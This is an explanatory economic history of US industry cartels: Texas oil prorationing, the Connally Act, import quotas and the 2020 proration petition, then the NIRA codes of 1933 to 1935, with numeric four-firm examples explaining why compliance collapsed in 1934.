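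The new law banned interstate shipment of hot oil and anything made from it. Officials could require a federal certificate for each shipment from a given area, and a railroad that refused oil without one was no longer liable for damages. Violators faced a fine of up to $2,000 or six months in prison, and the government could seize the oil. The President had to suspend the ban if he found that too little oil was moving between states to meet demand. This protected buyers in case the states restricted output too much.

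Enforcement was cheap. It took 78 people, 60 of them in the field, and Ickes put the cost of checking shipments at about a tenth of a cent per barrel. In the fiscal year before the 1937 hearings, the federal office in East Texas received applications covering 225 million barrels and refused about 1 percent of that volume. The government also brought 98 criminal cases, and 61 ended in guilty pleas.

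| Period | Posted price in East Texas | Estimated hot oil, barrels a day | Main enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1933 | 50 cents | up to 380,000 | State inspectors and tenders |
| May 1933 | 10 to 25 cents | about 200,000 above a doubled limit | State inspectors and tenders |
| Autumn 1934 | $1 | at least 100,000 | State tenders and section 9(c) |
| Mid-1935 to mid-1936 | $1 to $1.15 | 6,000 in refused applications | State tenders and the Connally Act |

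The last figure is not comparable with the others because it leaves out oil that nobody tried to ship openly. But Thompson testified that hot oil had just about disappeared. He had every reason to praise the system, but evidence from the gasoline market supports him. A federal official who had studied refiners' accounts told the committee that independent refiners had lost up to 20 cents a barrel before the Act and began to make money around the time it took effect.

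The price of crude, however, had reached $1 seventeen months before the Act, and it stayed there after section 9(c) and then the whole NIRA were struck down. Hot oil made up around 15 percent of national production in March 1933 and about 4 percent, or 100,000 barrels a day, in 1934. The limits could apparently support the price of crude even when 4 percent of production was illegal, though refiners who had to compete with illegal gasoline suffered. To help them, Ickes's department had tried having large companies buy surplus gasoline, a practice that later led to criminal convictions in the *Socony-Vacuum* case.

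Consumers had benefited from cheap crude, contrary to what Ickes told the committee, and motorists paid for at least part of the recovery in crude prices. The average price of gasoline in 50 cities, before tax, was 10.8 cents a gallon on June 1, 1933, when crude was still cheap, and 14.3 cents at the end of the year. Under the Connally Act, it rose from 13.2 cents in March 1935 to 14.0 cents in December 1936.

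Some oil beyond the quota still reached the market. Texas confiscated hot oil and sold it inside the state, where it replaced legal oil that could then be sold elsewhere. Producers later evaded the limits through slanted wells. Time reported that state investigators, guarded by 30 Texas Rangers, found producers using such wells to steal oil in the East Texas field.

### Holding the states together

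The Connally Act enforced whatever limit a state chose, so it did not stop a state from choosing a high one. The Interstate Oil Compact, which Congress approved in 1935, did not fill this gap. Its members promised to pass and keep laws against waste, and met every quarter to compare methods. Thompson, who chaired its commission, told the senators that the Compact prohibited action to make oil scarce or expensive. The Compact also gave no one the power to punish a state for producing too much.

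The states still mostly kept to the federal demand forecasts, though Ickes warned that they might one day depart widely from them. One likely reason is that so few states were involved. Five states with production controls accounted for 73 percent of national output, and each published its limits every month, so the others could see at once if one of them tried to take a larger share. Once federal law had made each state's total reasonably reliable, the cartel of hundreds of East Texas producers had in effect become a cartel of about five states with published limits. In the earlier model, having fewer members and being able to see their limits both make restraint easier to sustain.

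### Imports and the 100 percent allowable

Foreign producers belonged to neither arrangement. After the Second World War, the Railroad Commission tried and failed to persuade countries such as Mexico and Venezuela to coordinate their output with Texas, according to Phenomenal World's *Hot Oil* (2020). As production grew in Venezuela and the Persian Gulf, the Commission made room for it by lowering Texas allowables.

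Each barrel of imports that replaced domestic oil affected Texas wells like a barrel of lost demand, and the cut again fell on the wells without an exemption. High domestic prices made the problem worse by attracting more foreign oil.

Phenomenal World's *The Price of Oil* describes how independent producers used their political influence to obtain quotas on the large companies' imports. Several of those companies had fields abroad and opposed the quotas. President Eisenhower made import limits mandatory in March 1959, after a voluntary program had failed to hold imports down. He cited national security, since the country would need a strong oil industry in a war.

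That argument had some force. The Texas Observer (2008) credits spare capacity in Texas with making Arab embargo threats ineffective during the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Six-Day War of 1967. But shutting out foreign oil also used up American reserves sooner, which Ickes had warned against in 1937. The quotas protected the price of Texas oil, so buyers paid more, but they did not restore much of the state's output, as the low allowables of the 1960s show.

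The system ended because demand caught up with supply, not because of defection or a court ruling. American oil production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day, while demand kept growing. On March 16, 1972, the Commission set the allowable for the following month at 100 percent, because buyers wanted all the oil that Texas wells could properly produce. At that level the limit no longer restrained output, and Texas had no idle wells to open when foreign producers withheld oil.

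The Commission could still have ordered cuts to raise the price. But the country now needed more foreign oil, and the federal government abandoned the import quotas in 1973, so imports would have replaced much of what Texas held back. Influence over the world price passed to OPEC, which had taken the Railroad Commission as its model.

### The request for new cuts in 2020

Texas producers asked for limits again when the COVID-19 pandemic cut demand for oil. Pioneer Natural Resources and Parsley Energy, both producers in the Permian Basin of West Texas, petitioned the Commission to determine reasonable market demand and restrict output across the state. The Texas Oil and Gas Association, an industry group, opposed the petition.

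On April 20, 2020, the main American oil futures contract traded below minus $37 a barrel. It was about to expire, and sellers were paying to avoid taking delivery of oil they could not store. The June contract was still at about $13 the next day, when the commissioners put off their decision on prorationing, according to Hart Energy. Chairman Wayne Christian wanted to see what other states and the federal government would do. McGinnis Lochridge's *Railroad Commission of Texas Decision on Prorating Oil Production* adds that Commissioner Christi Craddick wanted legal advice on whether an order could cover the whole state and exempt marginal wells and small operators, since exemptions were an old source of dispute.

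The Commission dismissed the petition on May 5, two to one. Christian argued in the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Christian Votes No on Proration* that companies should decide for themselves how much to cut, and that the industry needed regulatory certainty. Commissioner Ryan Sitton dissented only because he wanted the Commission to determine market demand. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Texas regulators steer clear of mandating oil production cuts* notes that Sitton's earlier proposal had made Texas cuts conditional on cuts elsewhere. All three commissioners agreed that Texas alone could not significantly change world production, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Prorationing in Texas Is Out* (2020).

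Texas produced 42 percent of American oil in February 2020, close to its 45 percent share in 1953. But import quotas no longer separated the American market from the rest of the world, and Texas produced only about a twentieth of the world's oil. A 20 percent cut in Texas would have removed about 1 percent of world supply, and other producers could have replaced it.

Phenomenal World accepted that Texas would need partners and proposed that the United States coordinate state limits with OPEC and its allies. The Connally Act, which is still in force, would be used to stop oil produced above those limits from crossing state lines. Phenomenal World also warned that output cut voluntarily in a slump would return as soon as prices rose, setting off another crash. The proposal would have met the commissioners' main objection, but only by making American production depend on negotiations with foreign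 governments.

Scott Sheffield, who ran Pioneer at the time of the petition, was later accused of seeking similar restraint without a state order. In May 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law, challenged part of Exxon Mobil's $64.5 billion purchase of Pioneer. It alleged that Sheffield had used public statements and private messages to encourage American producers to hold back output, and had discussed production with officials from OPEC countries. Exxon settled by agreeing to keep him off its board, the FTC made the order final in January 2025, and Sheffield sued. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Tosses Orders Against Exxon, Chevron Board Appointments* (2025) reported that he denied colluding with OPEC, as did John Hess, the head of another oil company, whom a similar order kept off Chevron's board.

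The FTC, by then under new leadership, withdrew both orders in July 2025. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025) explains that Exxon and Pioneer together held only a low single-digit share of the world crude market, and that Sheffield's statements could not make up for the original complaint's failure to show how the merger itself would make coordination more likely. The agency therefore rejected its own case against the merger, but no court had ruled on whether Sheffield had tried to organize cuts.

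## Letting an industry write its own binding rules: the NIRA codes of 1933

The federal ban on hot oil was one section of the *National Industrial Recovery Act*. In Title I of that law, the U.S. Congress also let other industries write their own limits. A trade association could submit a code of fair competition, a set of rules for its whole industry. Once the President approved it, the code bound every firm in the industry, including firms that had opposed it.

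Under the Act, the antitrust laws did not apply to anything firms did to comply with an approved code. Violating a code became a crime, with a fine of up to $500 for each day of violation. The President could restrict imports that threatened to undermine a code, and for the first year he could also require firms in an industry to get a license to operate. Congress thus offered firms nearly everything a private cartel lacks. Title I was due to expire after two years, but the Supreme Court struck down the code system about three weeks before then.

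In return, firms had to accept minimum wages and maximum hours. Every code also had to give workers the right to organize and bargain collectively, and no employer could require them to join a company union. Taylor and Klein explain that supporters of the Act blamed the Depression on cutthroat competition and expected higher wages to raise demand, which would in turn increase production and employment. The average wage in June 1933 was 35 cents an hour, and 338 of the 578 codes in a congressional study set a minimum of 40 cents or more.

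The four-firm example shows why firms might take this offer. Under ordinary competition each earns 324. Suppose higher wages raise the unit cost from 10 to 20, but the code lets the firms act like a single seller. Together they then sell 40 units at a price of 60, and each earns 400. They come out ahead as long as the unit cost stays below 28. Buyers pay for both the higher wages and the higher profits, because the price rises from 28 to 60. Output also falls from 72 units to 40, which makes it harder to see how the bargain would create jobs. Congress declared that it wanted to avoid "undue restriction of production", but allowed restrictions that were temporarily necessary.

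### From a draft to a binding code

In *Cartels or Fair Competition?* (1999), Taylor picked one code at random from several hundred, and it covered the makers of wood-cased pencils. Their trade association, the Lead Pencil Institute, submitted a draft on August 23, 1933. The industry was running at 35 percent of capacity, and the institute complained that producers of cheap, low-quality pencils were driving the better ones out of business.

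The draft would have created a thorough cartel. Each producer would get a maximum share of sales, and capacity that entered the industry after the Act would get none. Existing firms could not expand until the industry had run at 80 percent of capacity for six months, more than double its rate at the time. The institute's accountants would audit every firm each quarter, and firms could not hire one another's workers. The minimum wage would be 30 to 32½ cents an hour, depending on the region.

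Drafts went to the National Recovery Administration (NRA), which ran the program. A deputy administrator judged whether a draft fairly represented everyone involved, including small firms, workers and consumers. After a public hearing, the final version went to the head of the agency, General Hugh Johnson. The NRA's *Proposed code of fair competition for wood-cased lead pencil industry* (1933) was a revision dated October 14, and the hearing took place on November 6. Johnson signed the *Code of Fair Competition for the Wood Cased Lead Pencil Manufacturing Industry* (1934) on the President's behalf on February 17, 1934.

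By then the quotas had gone, along with the ban on hiring rivals' workers. The minimum wage had risen to 36 cents for men, but employers could still pay women 32½ cents and anyone in Tennessee 30 cents. All three rates were below the industry's 1931 average of 40.2 cents. Johnson's report to Roosevelt predicted that shorter hours would create 564 jobs, but its figures for 1931 imply only about 350 if total hours stayed the same.

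Most of the basic price rules survived. Within ten days, each producer had to file a price list with the code authority, the body that administered the code, and could not sell below its listed prices. The code authority had seven voting members, all chosen by the industry. Johnson could add up to three nonvoting members and overrule the authority's decisions. With his approval, the authority could work out a "fair minimum price" for pencils that retailed at five cents or less, and reject any price list that went below it.

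Johnson suspended several clauses for further study, including a schedule of maximum discounts, rules on resale prices, and a penalty for dealers who sold foreign pencils that did not meet the industry's standards. Approval of the price rules depended on pencils remaining available at customary prices, such as one cent each or three for five cents. This gave shoppers some protection, but manufacturers could still charge dealers more. Johnson assured Roosevelt that consumers would benefit because "quality would become more of a factor in competition than price."

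### How the codes restrained output

Open price filing, the most common price rule, appeared in 451 of at least 677 codes by Taylor's count. It solves the problem of secret discounts that Stigler described. Many codes also required advance notice of a price change, so that rivals could match it on the day it took effect. Suppose one firm in the four-firm example announces a cut from 55 to 50 and the other three follow. The four firms together sell 50 units, and each earns 500, down from 506 at the old price. The first firm has gained no customers from its rivals. Under the final pencil code, new price lists took effect as soon as a firm filed them, so a price-cutter could briefly win some orders before the others responded.

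Minimum prices reduce output because customers buy less when the price is higher. If the floor in the example is 55, customers buy 45 units, and no firm needs a quota. The fishing tackle code set such a floor by prohibiting sales below the "reasonable cost of production and distribution." But a price floor doesn't determine which firm gets the sales, so firms that cannot cut prices will compete through gifts, packaging and advertising, just as Texas producers under a per-well quota competed by drilling more wells. This probably explains some of the codes' stranger rules. Shoe manufacturers had to charge more if they used special boxes. Pencil makers could not display their products at dealers' conventions, print the inside pages of their catalogs in color, or copy a rival's new type of pencil for a year.

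Taylor counts 91 codes with direct production quotas. The pencil makers' draft shows that a quota can work without fixing total output. A producer already selling its maximum share of the industry's total gains nothing by cutting its price to attract more customers. The firms can then keep prices high, and total output falls to what customers will buy at those prices.

Limits on capacity work more slowly. The National Recovery Administration's *Code of Fair Competition for the Iron and Steel Industry* (1933) prohibited building new blast furnaces and adding steelmaking capacity. The ban could hardly have reduced production at the time, because steelmakers had been running at 15 percent of capacity or less in the winter and only slightly above 50 percent in July 1933. It protected existing firms from new competitors, and from more efficient plants, once demand recovered.

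Steelmakers also had to publish base prices for particular places, called basing points, and add the rail freight from there to the customer. Otherwise, a firm could have kept to its official price but discounted delivery. For the same reason, the code controlled deductions for buyers who used cheaper transport than rail.

### What officials could check

The government received more than 700 applications for codes in the first six weeks, about 17 a day. Taylor and Klein cite the political scientist Donald Brand's finding that officials could not review every provision, so the early codes came closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written. The two codes described here fit that account. Steelmakers presented theirs on July 15, and Roosevelt signed it 35 days later with the ban on new furnaces intact. The pencil makers waited almost six months and lost their quotas. But two codes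 are weak evidence, and the steel industry was far larger and had more influence in Washington.

Officials did examine the steel code. At the hearing, the industry withdrew a section on employee representation plans, which critics had attacked. Three advisory boards, for labor, industry and consumers, approved the code, and the government made the first 90 days a trial period. But officials got much of their information about the industry from the industry itself. K. M. Simpson, the deputy administrator who reviewed the code, reported the steelmakers' assurance that it would change little in practice. Several people had protested against the code's price rules, and Simpson dismissed their objections because they had not "satisfactorily established" them.

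Simpson said openly that he expected firmer prices to bring the steelmakers "substantial increases in profits," which would partly compensate them for higher labor costs. He still made the finding the Act required, that the code would not permit monopolistic practices. Johnson later made the same finding for the pencil industry's code.

Industry also kept control after approval. The directors of the American Iron and Steel Institute, the trade association that had submitted the steel code, also administered it. Johnson and one or two representatives could attend their meetings and make recommendations. The President could cancel the code, but that was a drastic response to a single bad decision. According to *Blunt Criticism of Codes*, a United Press Association news report of May 1934, the lawyer Clarence Darrow complained that such arrangements left big industries "trying themselves."

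### Small firms or large ones

Firms in an industry rarely all want the same rules, so it matters which of them controlled the drafting. Alexander (1997), in *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries Under the National Recovery Administration*, argues that where costs differed widely, NRA officials let majorities of small, high-cost firms impose codes on their rivals. Suppose one firm in the four-firm example still has a cost of 10 per unit, but the other three have a cost of 30. If each firm has one vote, the three can set the minimum price that suits them best, which is 65. If customers then divide their purchases equally among the four firms, the result is as follows.

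| | Ordinary competition | Code written by the high-cost firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 40 | 65 |
| Total output | 60 | 35 |
| Profit of the low-cost firm | 900 | 481 |
| Profit of each high-cost firm | 100 | 306 |

The code triples the profits of the majority but cuts the efficient firm's profits by almost half. This gives the efficient firm a strong incentive to break the code, and Alexander uses the conflict to explain much of the collapse in compliance in 1934. A case study, a formal model and data from the Census of Manufactures support the conclusion that cost differences undermined the codes. However, the argument assumes that small firms controlled the drafting, so the data support that claim only indirectly.

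Darrow reached nearly the opposite view. In March 1934, after senators complained that the codes were hurting small businesses, Roosevelt appointed a review board chaired by Darrow. *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board* (Hannon, 2010) reports that in less than four months the board held 57 public hearings, reviewed 3,375 complaints and investigated 34 codes, which covered more than half of the workers under the NRA. The board concluded that virtually all 34 codes had given the more powerful firms an opportunity to take or extend control of their industry. Darrow later told the Senate that small firms could survive only by charging less than big ones, and that minimum prices prevented this.

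The board's methods were poor. One of its members, the banker John Sinclair, refused to sign the first report because the board had hired no professional researchers and had heard mostly one side. Johnson called the report superficial and inaccurate. He was defending his own agency, but the Brookings Institution, a research organization, also judged the board badly equipped to gather and analyze evidence. The board's lawyer, Lowell Mason, pointed out that the board notified the code authorities of hearings and let them cross-examine witnesses, which the NRA had not allowed at its own hearings. Still, the 3,375 complaints show only that many people had grievances, not how often large firms had written the rules.

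Both accounts could be right about different industries. Darrow testified, in the Senate hearings published as *Investigation of National Recovery Administration*, that when the board expected to be shut down soon, it took up the most important codes, mostly those of the largest industries, such as steel, oil and motion pictures. Its findings therefore offer little evidence about the hundreds of smaller industries, where a majority of small firms may have had more influence. The Act allowed for both outcomes because it required a trade association to be "truly representative" of its industry without specifying whether to count firms or their output. The steel institute reported that the code's signers had 90 percent of the industry's capacity, a measure that gives large firms the most weight. If officials counted firms instead, small ones could outvote large ones. Taylor's later book, *Deconstructing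 the Monolith* (2019), finds that the codes and their effects differed greatly between industries, so the same kind of firm probably did not control all of them.

The two accounts conflict on costs. In Alexander's, small firms are the expensive producers, while Darrow thought big firms had to charge more because their expenses were higher. In both, a minimum price hurts whichever firms would otherwise have charged less. The pencil makers' draft fits that description, since the institute openly blamed cheap producers for the industry's troubles. But it is hard to tell whether large or small firms had the advantage in that industry. The approved code even favored small producers in winning new dealers. A producer with at least 15 percent of the industry's sales could not open a new account for an order of less than $100, while one with under 5 percent could do so for $50.

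## Punishing violators: why compliance with the NIRA codes collapsed in 1934

The government had two ways to make firms obey their codes. It could prosecute violators or take away a public emblem that was supposed to bring in customers.

Taylor and Klein point out that the maximum fine of $500 a day would have paid for 1,250 hours of work at a 40-cent minimum wage, so it could badly hurt a small firm. The U.S. Congress attached jail only to breaches of the President's own regulations and of any business licenses he required, although Taylor and Klein list up to six months in jail as a penalty for violating a code. Roosevelt's (1933) *Executive Order 6337* partly closed this gap by making it a jailable offense to falsely claim to be complying with a code or to misuse the program's emblem.

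The administration expected the Blue Eagle, the NRA's emblem, to do more than the courts to secure compliance. Because codes took months to negotiate, Roosevelt asked every employer in July 1933 to sign a temporary "blanket code" with a minimum wage of 35 to 40 cents an hour and a shorter working week. Firms that signed could display the eagle in their windows, on their products and in their advertisements, as long as they also obeyed the code later adopted for their industry. Shoppers signed pledges at the post office to support these firms. Hugh Johnson, the head of the NRA, predicted that losing the eagle would be "a sentence of economic death."

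Many firms seem to have believed him. Taylor (2007), in *Buy Now! Buy Here!*, reports that the White House received 10,000 telegrams from businessmen the day after the announcement, and that by Johnson's count 96 percent of commercial and industrial firms had signed up by November. Shopkeepers with no employees, whom the program did not cover, asked for the emblem because they feared a boycott.

Henry Ford refused to sign the automobile code. Newspapers attacked him, and several state governments announced that they would stop buying his cars. Yet Ford kept its share of the American market throughout the NIRA period without the Blue Eagle emblem. Taylor warns against concluding that the emblem never mattered, since the press had told everyone that Ford's wages and hours were already better than the code required. Shoppers knew much less about an ordinary store, and the eagle in its window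 might be their only information about how it treated its workers. This is a reasonable defense, but the size of the boycott threat remains uncertain because the evidence for it comes from firms' fears rather than lost sales.

### From a complaint to a court

The NRA had no procedure for removing an eagle until October 1933, when it created a Compliance Division with 54 offices and about 1,400 staff. A case then went through these steps:

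1. Someone filed a written complaint, and a field officer investigated and tried to persuade the firm to comply.
2. If that failed, the local compliance director invited the owner in to discuss the case. The director could explain the rules and threaten further action, but could not punish anyone.
3. The national compliance director in Washington held a closed hearing and, if the firm had violated its code, asked it to sign a promise to comply.
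4. If it still did not comply, Johnson's office sent a telegram ordering it to take down the eagle and hand its emblems to the local postmaster.
5. The NRA's lawyers could refer the case to the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission, since the NRA itself could not impose a fine.

On October 11, 1933, nearly three months after the Blue Eagle was introduced as the emblem of compliance, the NRA sent its first telegram withdrawing the emblem, to a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana. Few firms ever lost it. A government committee later counted the cases the NRA had handled by May 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the codes.

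| Stage | Cases | Share of all complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints received | 155,102 | 100% |
| Judged valid but handled in state offices | 88,872 | 57% |
| Referred to Washington | 7,136 | 4.6% |
| Passed to the NRA's lawyers | 2,064 | 1.3% |
| Reached a court | 564 | 0.4% |

Many of the 564 cases were still pending when the codes fell. Even convicted firms could receive small fines. Forman, a federal district judge, recorded that one company pleaded guilty to ten counts in September 1934 and paid $100 for each, or $1,000 in total. If all 564 cases had ended in a fine of that size, the average across the roughly 96,000 valid complaints would have been about $6. This figure is rough because several complaints could concern the same firm, and it leaves out the back wages that compliance boards made violators pay, which could far exceed $6. On the other hand, many violations probably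 drew no complaint.

Officials relied on workers and rivals to report violations, and both had reasons to keep quiet. *Executive Order 6711* (Roosevelt, 1934) forbade employers to dismiss or demote workers who complained, but it came only in May 1934. The NRA was supposed to keep complainants' names secret, but one senator charged that its staff tipped off big companies when a small firm reported them.

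### How likely punishment had to seem

Taylor and Klein put the two sanctions into one condition. In a single period, a firm complies as long as

θ1·BE + θ2·F ≥ (defect − collude) + γ.

The left side is what the firm expects to lose by breaking the code, and the right side is what it gains.

- θ1 is the probability, in the firm's own estimation, that it will lose the Blue Eagle.
- BE is the business it thinks it would lose with the emblem.
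- θ2 is the probability it assigns to being fined or jailed.
- F is the cost to it of the fine and the jail term.
- "Defect − collude" is the extra profit from breaking the limit while the others keep to it.
- γ is the cost of complying, mostly higher wages, which a violator avoids.

In the four-firm example, a firm makes an extra profit of 285 by defecting. Suppose that complying costs 50 and that a punished violator loses 1,000, of which 600 is lost business and 400 is fines. If the two penalties always come together, a firm complies only if it thinks the probability of punishment is at least (285 + 50)/1,000 = 33.5 percent. If shoppers stop caring about the emblem, only the fine remains, and the required probability rises to 84 percent. If the fine were then below 335, a firm would violate the code even if punishment were certain.

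A slow procedure weakens the threat further. A firm that gains 335 in each of three periods before anyone punishes it has collected 1,005, so a penalty of 1,000 no longer deters it.

The emblem could also give loyal firms a reason not to respond to a violation by breaking the limit themselves. If a violator loses 600 in business and its three rivals share it equally, each gains 200, slightly more than the 190 each loses when one firm breaks the limit. Taylor and Klein call this the "good-patriot" effect. It works only if officials take the emblem away.

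Taylor and Klein argue that the codes collapsed because firms came to expect less punishment for violating them. The legal penalties stayed the same, and the real chance of suffering them seems to have been low all along. Interest rates did not rise either, so firms had no new financial reason to prefer profits now to profits later. In their account, firms at first greatly overestimated the danger of being punished. Those with the lowest estimates broke the codes first, and the others lowered their own estimates when they saw that little happened to the violators.

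One unpunished violation can lead other firms to defect. Suppose the four firms put the chance of punishment at 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent, and each remaining firm lowers its estimate by 10 points whenever a violation goes unpunished. The first firm defects because its estimate is below the threshold of 33.5 percent. If it goes unpunished, the second firm's estimate drops to 30 percent and it defects too. Then the third defects, and then the fourth. The example ignores how the gain from defecting would change as more firms defected, but it shows why firms that had been willing to comply could stop within months even though the penalties had not changed.

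David Mason, the head of the lumber industry's code authority, similarly reported that most firms obeyed for many months because they feared the consequences of not doing so. Then a few violators went unpunished, grew bolder and encouraged their neighbors, and by June 1934 the code had almost no effect. Mason thought a few early prosecutions would have prevented this. The head of the macaroni industry's code authority spent 1934 pleading with officials to prosecute large firms that he accused of breaking the price rules. By January 1935 he complained that members no longer believed anyone who said the code could be enforced. Both men had an interest in blaming Washington for failures during their tenure, but the complaint counts support their accounts.

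In Lincoln, Nebraska, the entire local compliance board resigned in December 1933 because Washington had ignored the cases it sent. Its members estimated that only 30 percent of the city's firms were complying, although almost all firms still displayed the eagle. Violators' continued use of the eagle probably did more harm than the lack of fines, because shoppers could not use it to favor honest firms if dishonest ones displayed it too. Once θ1 was close to zero, there was therefore little reason for BE to stay high.

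The NRA tried to look tougher. On February 28, 1934, the wife of Pennsylvania's governor charged that sweatshops in hundreds of the state's towns were displaying the Blue Eagle. The next day the NRA called for its removal from 12 large firms and referred 11 of the cases for legal action. In an April memo, its chief lawyer proposed a "Machiavellian" strategy of threats and tricks against well-known local violators. Widespread prosecution was risky because the NRA's lawyers doubted that the law would survive in court. Among district judges who ruled on the law's constitutionality, 71 percent of Republicans decided against the NRA and 80 percent of Democrats decided in its favor. The lawyers therefore chose their judges carefully, and firms in districts with unfavorable judges had little to fear.

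### The evidence from advertisements

No one recorded how much firms valued the Blue Eagle emblem, so Taylor and Klein measured how often firms used it in newspaper advertisements. They checked the first 25 advertisements in each of eight newspapers every Thursday from August 1933 to June 1935. Up to 44 percent carried the emblem in September and October 1933. The share fell to about 22 percent by January 1934 and was around 5 percent from January 1935.

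The decline partly reflects individual firms dropping the eagle, not only a change in which firms bought space. Of seven companies with fairly stable advertisements in the *Christian Science Monitor*, five removed the eagle from an advertisement they otherwise kept. The timing varied a great deal by city. Between October and December 1933, the share fell from 44 to 14 percent in the Lansing paper but only from 57 to 56 percent in the *Chicago Tribune*.

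The share also tended to be lower in weeks with more complaints about violations of price and other trade-practice rules, with a correlation of −0.61 between November 1933 and January 1935. This is fairly strong, but two series that both trend over time often correlate without one causing the other. Complaints are also an imperfect count of violations, because people may stop reporting them once they see that nothing happens.

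Taylor and Klein then tested whether output followed the emblem. They used monthly data from 1927 to 1937 for 66 industries, 30 of which also had wage data, and controlled for changes in the money supply, government spending and unused capacity. In months when an industry's code was in force, its output grew about 0.6 percentage points more slowly than it otherwise would have. Over a year, that would leave output roughly 7 percent lower.

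Accounting for the share of advertisements that carried the eagle emblem changed the result sharply. Each additional percentage point was associated with 0.13 points less output growth per month. Apart from this, output grew 1.4 points faster per month under a code. The two effects cancel out when about 11 percent of advertisements carry the eagle. Above that share the codes slowed growth, so the estimates imply that they held back output in 1933 but no longer did in 1935.

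The pattern fits Taylor and Klein's account, but the estimated effect seems too large to come from compliance with the codes alone. When the share of advertisements showing the emblem peaked at 44 percent, the estimates imply that output growth was more than 4 percentage points a month below normal. The share probably also reflected other changes that autumn. Taylor and Klein warn that their data omit important institutional changes. They add that causation could run the other way, with firms dropping the emblem because the cartels were already falling apart. They had too few months of data to test which came first.

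The evidence for mistaken beliefs therefore comes less from the regressions than from the combination of fixed penalties, rare prosecutions and the accounts of people who ran the codes. Mistaken beliefs still best explain why so many industries had trouble complying within a few months of one another.

### Cost differences and rules that were easy to check

Alexander attributes much of the crisis to cost differences between firms, and also thinks the firms behind the codes wrongly expected the NRA to enforce them. Her cost explanation is more useful for showing which firms would break a code first. In the earlier example, three firms with a unit cost of 30 imposed a minimum price of 65 on an efficient firm with a cost of 10. If the efficient firm cuts its price to 55 while the others stay at 65, it takes the whole market and its profit rises from 481 to 2,025. A high-cost firm that charges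 just under 65 raises its profit from 306 to about 1,225. If a violator also saves the compliance cost of 50 and the penalty is 2,000, the efficient firm complies only if it thinks punishment is at least 80 percent likely, while 48 percent is enough for the others.

Costs had differed since before the codes, so cost differences alone cannot explain why compliance broke down in 1934 and not in 1933. But they help explain why the macaroni industry's leader complained about large firms in particular. Cost differences and falling expectations seem to be two parts of the same explanation.

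Some rules were also easier to enforce than others. Krepps (1997), in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act*, compared industries with and without codes and found that the codes had no apparent effect on price-cost margins, the gap between what firms charged and what production cost them. He suggests that many of the codes' rules were unenforceable and that only the easily enforced ones mattered. Taylor and Klein report that industries whose codes required open price filing did much better at raising margins. Filed prices are easy to check against invoices, while checking a ban on selling below "reasonable cost" requires first agreeing on what each firm's costs are.

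Schuldt and Taylor (2018), in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance*, found that industries that already had trade associations colluded more successfully under the NIRA. An association could help write workable rules and monitor its members, so these industries may have depended less on the federal government.

The number of firms should matter too, but the evidence is disputed. Alexander (1994), in *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation*, estimated how much of an industry its largest firms had to control before collusion became profitable. She found a threshold of 60 percent in 1933, none in 1935 and 38 percent in 1937, which suggests that for a time the codes let even fragmented industries collude. Krepps found no such shift when he used the same set of industries for every year.

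### Did the codes raise prices?

Margins are an imprecise test for collusion because the codes also raised wages. In the four-firm example, when unit cost rises from 10 to 20, the price under ordinary competition rises from 28 to 36, so the margin shrinks from 18 to 16. Firms that kept the margin at 18 would be colluding a little, but a comparison of margins would show no change.

Studies of individual plants avoid this problem by looking at how prices behaved. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, found that macaroni makers' margins did not change, but their prices followed costs less closely, differed less from plant to plant and changed less often. A common minimum wage would not explain why prices followed costs less closely, though it could have narrowed the price differences by making costs more alike.

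*Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2013) tests for collusion among cement plants by checking whether a plant's price rises with its nearest neighbor's costs. If two nearby plants compete and one plant's costs rise, it charges more, and its neighbor can then raise its own price without losing customers. A plant that charges an agreed price has no need to react. Before the NIRA, a plant's price did rise with its nearest neighbor's costs. Once the NIRA was in force, that relationship disappeared.

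These findings are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in 1934, especially in macaroni, where the code's head had given up on enforcement by January 1935. This may be partly because some firms still complied. Firms also remained exempt from antitrust law until May 1935, so those that could police one another were free to continue doing so. The plant-level evidence shows that the codes changed how some firms set prices, but it does not show that buyers paid much more.

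All of this is harder to measure because the Census of Manufactures, on which several of these studies rely, took place only every second year. It covered 1933, when few codes were in force before the autumn, and 1935, when the codes ended in May. It missed 1934, which included the months when the codes probably had the most influence.

Taylor's *Deconstructing the Monolith* also found little evidence that code authorities could keep output far below the competitive level, or prices far above it, for long. The plausible estimates thus range from almost no effect to a moderate one that faded, well short of the effect of the full cartel in the four-firm example.

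### Did the codes slow the recovery?

Economists also disagree about how the codes affected the whole economy. In an influential 2004 article, Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argued that the NIRA and the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which strengthened unions, held back the recovery from the Depression. They wanted to explain why hours worked in the private sector, which were 27 percent below trend in 1933, were still 21 percent below it in 1939, although many of the shocks thought to have caused the Depression had reversed. Their argument drew new attention when the 2008 financial crisis revived interest in the New Deal (Levy Institute, 2024).

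Eggertsson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reached the opposite conclusion. In the slump, interest rates were near zero and people expected prices to fall, which made borrowing expensive in real terms. If the interest rate is zero and prices are expected to drop by 5 percent, a borrower pays a real rate of 5 percent. If the codes lead people to expect prices to rise by 2 percent instead, the real rate falls to −2 percent and people have a reason to spend now. In his model this gain outweighs the harm from monopoly. Ji (2021) points out in *The Effect of New Deal Policies Revisited* that the model has another equilibrium, in which the same policies reduce output.

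The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, cites work by the economist Christopher Hanes that counts against Eggertsson's account. Wages rose strongly between late 1936 and late 1937, while the government was acting to restrain inflation, so higher expected inflation is unlikely to explain the increase. Hanes attributes the unusual wage increases of the period to the codes and to union activity.

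If firms largely ignored the codes' price rules from the spring of 1934, those rules can't have held output down for years, as one side argues, or kept inflation expectations up, as the other does. Higher wages are a more plausible source of harm. Taylor and Klein found that real hourly earnings grew 2.7 percentage points a month faster in the months before an industry's own code took effect, when the blanket code applied to most firms. After that, the additional growth was too small to distinguish from zero. So wages had already risen before the compliance crisis began.

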